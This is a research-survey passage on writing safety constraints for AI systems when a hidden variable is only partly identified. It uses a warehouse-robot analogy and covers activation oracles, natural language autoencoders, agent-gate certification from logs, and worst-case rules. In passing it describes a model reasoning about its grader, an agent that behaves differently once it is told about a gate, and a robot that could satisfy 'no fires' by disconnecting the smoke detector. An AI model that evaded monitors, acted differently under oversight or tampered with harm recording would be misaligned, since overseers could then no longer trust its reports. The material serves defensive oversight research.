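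A probe for solvent also needs the right training examples. If its labels come from officers who read the papers, and the papers are always right in training, the probe may find the robot's representation of the papers instead of its representation of the content. Theorem 5.2 describes the same ambiguity for the robot. Labels from opened crates would remove the ambiguity only if some of those crates had false papers.

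An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes/no classification, and prediction of nearby text. They tested it on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. The oracle had never seen activations from models with this kind of extra training. When a model gave hints about a secret word without saying it, the oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For models that followed a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

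Later oracles are better but still unreliable. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) raised the score on a broad benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where chance is 0, but they report that their oracle still often invents details. On the secret-word task, an oracle answered correctly 46.6% of the time. Accuracy was 94.3% in cases where at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed, but these made up only 19.4% of all cases.

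*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) found that asking an oracle to state its confidence gave no useful signal. The most accurate method was to have the oracle score each entry on a list of possible answers. An overseer can use this method to test for solvent only if they already suspect it and put it on the list. Otherwise they must rely on open questions, where agreement between repeated answers was the best guide.

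### Descriptions that need no question

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in words without needing a question. One language model writes the description, a second reconstructs the activation from it, and the pair is trained to make the reconstruction accurate. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that this approach can bring up concepts the researcher did not anticipate, as an overseer with a missing variable needs. It also reports that the original autoencoders made false claims about the model's input text, and that training did not reduce the rate of these claims.

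*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a real case that resembles the discovery of an unnamed variable. In an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 during its training, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model was reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

In their own, more systematic tests, they asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and a writer's native language. For each of 32 phrasings of the question, the model answered once from the text and once from descriptions of its own activations. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every phrasing, so the activations contained information that its direct answers did not reflect. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text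 alone, so descriptions have less room to improve a stronger model's answers.

All the abilities that Bazzani and Mossing measured improved early in training, but the ability to identify a book's period then got worse even as reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that training may crowd out useful information that contributes little to reconstruction. Briefly rewarding true claims at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate.

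*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can show that the descriptions are true. Suppose the first model swaps the words "water" and "solvent" in its descriptions, and the second model swaps them back. The reconstruction is as good as before, but an overseer who reads the descriptions literally will put the wrong crates beside the heater. The swapped concepts in the driving example went unnoticed for the same reason.

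Denamganaï also measured how well descriptions help a reader, in this case a language model, tell a true account of a conversation from fluent accounts with one or two false claims. A score of 0% means that the descriptions did not help, and 100% means that the reader always ranked the true account first.

| Evidence | Score |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder's description, Qwen2.5-7B | 12% |
| Autoencoder's description, Gemma-3-12B | About 25% |
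| Activation oracle's answer | 19% |
| Full transcript | 92–100% |

The descriptions identified the right conversation fairly well but lost most of the details that separated true accounts from false ones. For Qwen, a reconstructor that had never trained with the describing model did just as well, so a private code between the two models did not explain the failure.

Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which a transcript can't settle. The correct labels came from running the model again without the hint. A linear probe found this information in the activations, but readers recovered little of it from the autoencoders' descriptions, which never mentioned the hint.

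An overseer can still use unreliable descriptions as suggestions. If flammable vapour appears in the descriptions whenever the robot handles certain crates, the overseer can open some of those crates and some others for comparison. The results would show whether the suggestion was right and provide labels for training a probe that doesn't depend on the papers.

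## How should a constraint be written when the variable is only partly identified?

The robot has to put the crates somewhere before anyone has opened enough of them to learn what makes them burn, so the overseer needs a rule that is safe under every explanation that still fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls a quantity partially identified if the data and assumptions confine it to a set smaller than its logical range but larger than a single point. Econometricians call that set the identified set, and a constraint can use it directly.

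### The worst case over the equivalence class

Let 𝓜 be the set of models that the overseer considers possible and that reproduce the records exactly. Let harm_M(x, a) be the average harm that model M predicts for action a when the state features are x. The rule is to forbid a at x if

max over M in 𝓜 of harm_M(x, a) > limit.

If the true model is in 𝓜, no permitted action exceeds the limit, even though the overseer never learns which model is true. Where all the models agree, as the solvent and faulty-heater models do about the average harm in warehouse 1, the constraint is no stricter than it would be if the overseer knew the true model.

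The worst-case rule becomes more restrictive when the models disagree. Suppose the robot moves from warehouse 1 to a third building whose stock nobody has checked. If red paint causes fires, every red crate there will burn beside the heater, but if solvent causes them, a crate of any colour might burn. The worst-case risk is therefore 100% for every crate, and the rule bars all of them from the space beside the heater. If the class also contains models in which some unused aisle is dangerous, the rule closes that aisle too, and a wide enough class leaves the robot with no permitted action. The overseer then has to exclude some models by assumption, and the rule may be unsafe if those assumptions are wrong.

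*Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) found this trade-off in experiments on rules that assign treatments to patients. The worst-case rule came close to the best possible rule when the bounds were narrow and became more conservative when they were wide. Ordinary methods could do better when no hidden variable affected both the treatment and the outcome.

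A constraint can avoid ruling out every action by comparing a new rule with current practice. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) does this for risk scores that judges see before a trial. It computes the worst case for a new policy relative to the existing one, and tests whether even that would be an improvement. In the warehouse, the human drivers would keep their jobs unless the robot did better under every model. Under this test the overseer can always keep current practice, but must then accept whatever harm it does.

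### How far the records could mislead

The width of the class often depends on one number that the data cannot supply. Ek and Zachariah (2025), in *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, limit the share of treated patients who get side effects but no benefit. Doctors may have chosen whom to treat by something the records omit. The method assumes that the true odds of treatment differ from the odds estimated from recorded features by at most a factor Γ. If the estimated probability of treatment is p̂, each treated patient in the records then stands for at most

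1 + Γ(1/p̂ − 1)

patients in the whole population. Adding up the harms with these weights gives an upper bound.

Drivers who smell solvent cause the same problem. Suppose that in warehouse 1 they put half of the harmless crates beside the heater but only one in twenty of the solvent crates. Overall, they put 36.5% of crates there, and 1.5% of all crates burn there. If a robot put every crate beside the heater, the bound on the share that burns would be 0.015 × (1 + 1.74Γ).

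| Assumed Γ | Upper bound on harm |
|---|---|
| 1 (drivers ignore the contents) | 4.1% |
| 2 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 11 | 30.2% |

The true figure is 30%, which falls within the bounds only if Γ is about 10.9 or more. An overseer with a 20% limit who thought a Γ of 5 was generous would let the robot start fires. Ek and Zachariah suggest choosing Γ by treating a recorded feature as missing and measuring how far the odds move. The overseer could do this with weight, but drivers probably care more about solvent than weight, so the resulting Γ would be too low.

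To account for limited data as well, the method learns a policy from one part of the records and uses the rest to compute an upper confidence bound on the harm. The limit then holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%, for every error in the odds up to Γ.

### One missing field in a log

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what an organisation can conclude from existing logs before it changes the controls on an AI agent. One such control is a gate, which decides whether each action the agent proposes may run. In one example, the current gate blocks every proposal and the new gate would let them all run. The log records the proposals, damage and costs. It does not record whether the agent's state is stale, which determines whether running a proposal does damage.

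Because the old gate blocks everything, the log is the same whether the state is stale 10% or 90% of the time. Under the new gate, the probability of damage would be 10% in the first case and 90% in the second. If the limit on that probability is between those figures, the worst-case rule rejects the new gate. Recording whether the state is stale would show how often it is, but recording the old gate's decisions would not, because they never vary.

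A log need not record every detail. Zhao and colleagues split the risk of a change into a part that replaying the log can determine and a part that needs new evidence. They prove that a coarse log determines the first part if and only if any two episodes with the same log entry contribute equally to it. This condition has the same form as the one from Jiao and colleagues, with log entries in place of observations.

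Suppose a new gate would end an episode as soon as a monitor's risk score passed 0.94, and the scores in a logged episode were 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The gate would have stopped this episode at the third step. If the log records only that harm occurred at some point, we can't tell whether it happened before the stop or after, and the gate would have prevented it only if it happened after. An episode where the gate would have prevented the harm can therefore have the same log entry as one where it would not, and collecting more episodes logged this way would not help us tell them apart.

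Zhao and colleagues tested a stopping gate using 300 episodes of an agent working in an isolated command-line environment. The lowest harm limit they could certify was 6.4% when the log recorded harm at each step and 15.9% when it did not. Both figures assume that the agent does not change its behaviour when it learns of the gate. When the researchers announced the gate in the agent's instructions, the gate stopped more episodes than they had predicted from the log.

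### A certificate based on average safety

Sometimes the data identify the average harm but not the hidden variable. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* bases a constraint on this average for systems that act over many steps. Records of people who can see the variable, such as the drivers who smell solvent, may overstate safety. In the paper's small example, an action that was safe every time in the records is safe only 55% of the time for a controller that cannot see the variable.

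The certificate uses a function Q(x, u). This is the probability that the system stays safe until the end of the episode if it takes action u now and follows a reference policy afterwards, averaged over the hidden variable. The certificate permits u if

Q(x, u) ≥ the average of Q(x, u′) over the reference policy's own choices u′.

Some action is always permitted, because the best action is at least as good as the average. Suppose that at the start the reference policy would stay safe with probability above 1 − ε. If the controller then takes only permitted actions, the expected probability of staying safe after a switch to the reference policy never falls below 1 − ε, because no permitted action lowers it. The overseer therefore needs a reference policy that is safe enough at the start, but it can be poor in other respects.

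The theorem assumes that the hidden variable depends only on the current visible state, not on anything earlier. That might be true of a slippery road, but it isn't true of a robot that carries one crate for many steps, because the contents stay the same throughout. It could be true if a new crate arrived at random at each step.

The overseer must also estimate Q correctly from misleading records. One way is to find a recorded mediator, a variable through which the action has its whole effect. In the warehouse this might be the temperature a crate reaches. Suppose that sunlight sometimes makes the far end as hot as the heater space, and that any solvent crate burns at that temperature. With the drivers described above, 4.1% of the crates beside the heater hold solvent, against 44.9% of those at the far end. These are also the fire rates among hot crates in the two places. Weighting them by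 how often the drivers use each place gives

0.365 × 0.041 + 0.635 × 0.449 = 0.30,

which is the correct average, although nobody recorded the contents. The calculation fails if the heater also throws sparks, because placement would then affect fires other than through temperature.

The paper tests the certificate on a simulated car that must obey a changing speed limit on a road of unknown slipperiness. The recorded drivers could see how slippery the road was and braked harder when it was more slippery. The certificate kept long-term safety above the required 80%, while a standard safety method that relied on the drivers' records did not. But the researchers supplied an unbiased estimate of Q, so the simulation did not test whether such an estimate can be learned from the records.

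### Caution without an answer

If the overseer cannot get better data before the robot acts, the remaining choice is how cautious to be about the models that fit. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward function that a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. In their example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that she expects to cross dirt and grass, and forgets about lava. They assume that she picks a reward w̃ with probability proportional to

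exp(β · V*(w̃)),

where V*(w̃) is the true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the places she had in mind, and β measures how good she is at choosing. Those places contained no lava, so a true reward that penalises lava explains her choice as well as one that does not. The robot draws a sample of possible true rewards and takes the path that does best under the worst of them.

In the hardest test, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 numerical readings for each square. The researchers fitted Alice's reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and targets. On maps with 5% lava, the cautious robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the reward literally. Both did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the three familiar types, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

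This kind of caution works when the raw observation contains the hidden variable and the danger looks unfamiliar. In warehouse 2, a crate of solvent produces the same image as a crate of water, so the robot would see nothing unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that their robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, and that the method needs a reasonable approximation of the true reward among its candidates.

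Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give a bound on harm that accounts for how plausible each theory is. They compare the possible theories to a committee with one member who is right, though nobody knows which. A vote could go against that member, but the most pessimistic member's estimate can't be lower than the right one. They rank theories by their probability given the data, and keep a theory only if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it, so that absurd theories don't block everything. If α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate among the kept theories is never below the true harm.

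Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 90% that red paint causes the fires and 10% that solvent does. Records from warehouse 1 never change these figures, because both theories predict the same records. In warehouse 2, the robot considers a crate that is not red. The paint theory predicts no harm, and the solvent theory predicts a 60% chance of harm. The weighted average is 6%, which is within a limit of 20%, although the true figure is 60%. With α = 0.05, the robot keeps both theories and refuses. A guarantee that holds with 95% probability would need α below 0.005. If nobody had thought of the solvent theory, its initial probability would be zero and there would be no guarantee.

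Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a simulated game in which an agent picks one of ten options on each of up to 25 turns, and dies if its reward passes a threshold. The safeguard rejected almost every action when α was low, but when α was close to 1 it rejected few and the agent often died. Even a safeguard given the true theory allowed many deaths when the limit was 10% per action. They calculate that an agent taking 25 actions with a 10% risk each would have a 93% chance of dying. Anyone setting a limit must therefore state whether it applies to one action or to a whole series of actions.

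Worst-case caution suits irreversible harms when refusing does little harm itself. For example, a robot that leaves the heater space empty loses only a minute per crate. But if the forbidden action were the only way to deliver urgent medicine, refusing could do more harm than the fire it prevents.

### Opening some crates

An overseer who suspects solvent can measure how common it is. If a share q of the crates in a new warehouse hold solvent, n randomly chosen crates will all be free of it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this probability 5%:

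q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 14 inspected crates contain no solvent, the bound is 19.3%, which meets a limit of 20%. With 13 crates, the bound would be 20.6%. Meeting a limit of 5% requires 59 clean crates, and meeting a limit of 1% requires 299.

The inspection can easily reject a warehouse that meets the limit. If 10% of the crates hold solvent, 14 random crates are all clean only 23% of the time. A plan to open 22 crates and allow one with solvent also enforces the 20% limit, and a warehouse with 10% solvent would pass it 34% of the time. The overseer has to choose the plan in advance, because adding crates after a bad result makes a false pass more likely. The sample must also be random, since 14 crates from the top of one stack may all have come from the same supplier.

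Measuring the suspected variable makes sense when the overseer can name it and it is practical to observe. The 14 crates bound only the average, so under a 20% limit the robot may still put a solvent crate beside the heater. If even one fire is unacceptable, someone has to open every crate or install a sensor.

### Adding features to the constraint

A gas sensor would let the overseer write "no crate with a high vapour reading beside the heater" and allow all other crates there. This kind of constraint is suitable when something observable at the time of the decision reveals the variable for each crate. However, adding features divides the data into smaller groups. Four suppliers and two lid types make eight kinds of crate, and a separate 19.3% bound for each kind would require 112 clean crates instead of 14.

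A feature that has no effect on the robot's task may still matter for safety, so it should not be dropped just to keep the list short. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of models that predict the consequences of actions, warns that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable needed to choose a safe action. For example, if the robot's reward is minutes saved, solvent is irrelevant to reward, since a crate of solvent takes as long to move as a crate of water. A model trained only to predict delivery times could therefore discard the vapour reading. Wang and colleagues identify this risk in systems that learn only what they need for planning towards a task.

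The learned side-effect penalties discussed earlier have the same weakness. The overseer should test a feature against records of harm before dropping it, and be slow to drop one if those records contain few cases of harm.

### Which evidence to collect next

Evidence is most useful when it changes the list of forbidden actions. Suppose the limit is 20% and the overseer has these ranges for heater placements.

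| Supplier | Lowest harm in any model | Highest harm in any model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | Open |
| B | 25% | 60% | Forbidden under every model |
| C | 0% | 15% | Permitted under every model |

Supplier B has the widest range, but no result within it would change the rule. Only A's range crosses the limit, so A's crates should be inspected next. In general, the overseer can list each test's possible results and work out which actions would still be open after each one. The best test leaves the fewest open actions for its cost.

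More safe/unsafe labels of the same kind do badly by this measure because every model in the class already predicts them. A perfect intervention, such as repainting crates at random, is worth the effort only if the models it separates disagree about an open action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to reward functions in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They compare data sources by how much ambiguity each leaves, and tasks by how much each can tolerate.

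*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) tests a strategy in which each question halves the largest gap. This avoids a long calculation between questions but more slowly reduces regret, which is how far the chosen behaviour falls short of the best behaviour under the true reward. Questioning stops once the worst-case regret is acceptable. Policies that minimised worst-case regret also did much better than policies that maximised worst-case value. This suggests that an overseer should use the worst case to decide what to forbid and regret to choose among the permitted actions.

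Zhao and colleagues considered two gates that refuse a risky action and let the agent try again. Their log of 7,200 episodes contained no such refusals, so they could not tell from it what the agent would do after one. Because they had saved the state of the system before each risky step, they needed to rerun only the episodes that a gate would have interrupted. Their rule required harm of at most 25% and a minimum rate of task success.

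| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes interrupted | 14% | 41% |
| Range of harm from the log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Harm estimated after the reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm in live tests | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve |

The reruns settled both decisions, which the log alone could not do, and used 15% as many agent calls as the live tests. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the number of reruns needed grows as the harm rate approaches the limit.

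### Writing the constraint on outcomes

The overseer could avoid naming a cause by writing "no fires" instead of "no solvent beside the heater". This covers solvent, batteries and anything else that burns. Trial placements can then serve as tests. Fourteen random placements without a fire give the same 19.3% bound as 14 inspections, and they also cover causes nobody has thought of. But if 30% of the crates hold solvent, about four of the 14 will burn, so the overseer would want to run the trial somewhere fireproof.

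A rule about outcomes still has to work before the outcome occurs. To decide whether to put down a crate, the robot must predict the chance of fire from what it can observe, so in warehouse 2 it can again use only the average harm. Someone must also observe the outcomes from which the robot learns. Fires are easy to notice, but if the harm is slow damage to workers' lungs, a rule against it has no effect until a doctor examines the workers and links the results to particular placements. If the labeller never suspects fumes, the harm from fumes remains undetermined, as in the belief-matrix analysis by Lang and colleagues.

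A system can also tamper with the observer that records harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which a variable means "harm occurred" with one in which it means "the system recorded harm". Both predict the same data as long as the recording works, so no amount of that data can favour the first. A robot that acts on the second theory could satisfy "no fires" by disconnecting the smoke detector. With a small enough α, the cautious set probably keeps both theories until the recording first fails. The safeguard can then reject the first attempt at tampering, if the first theory counts tampering as harm. This requires the overseer to include the detector's state in the definition of harm, and someone other than the robot to check that state.
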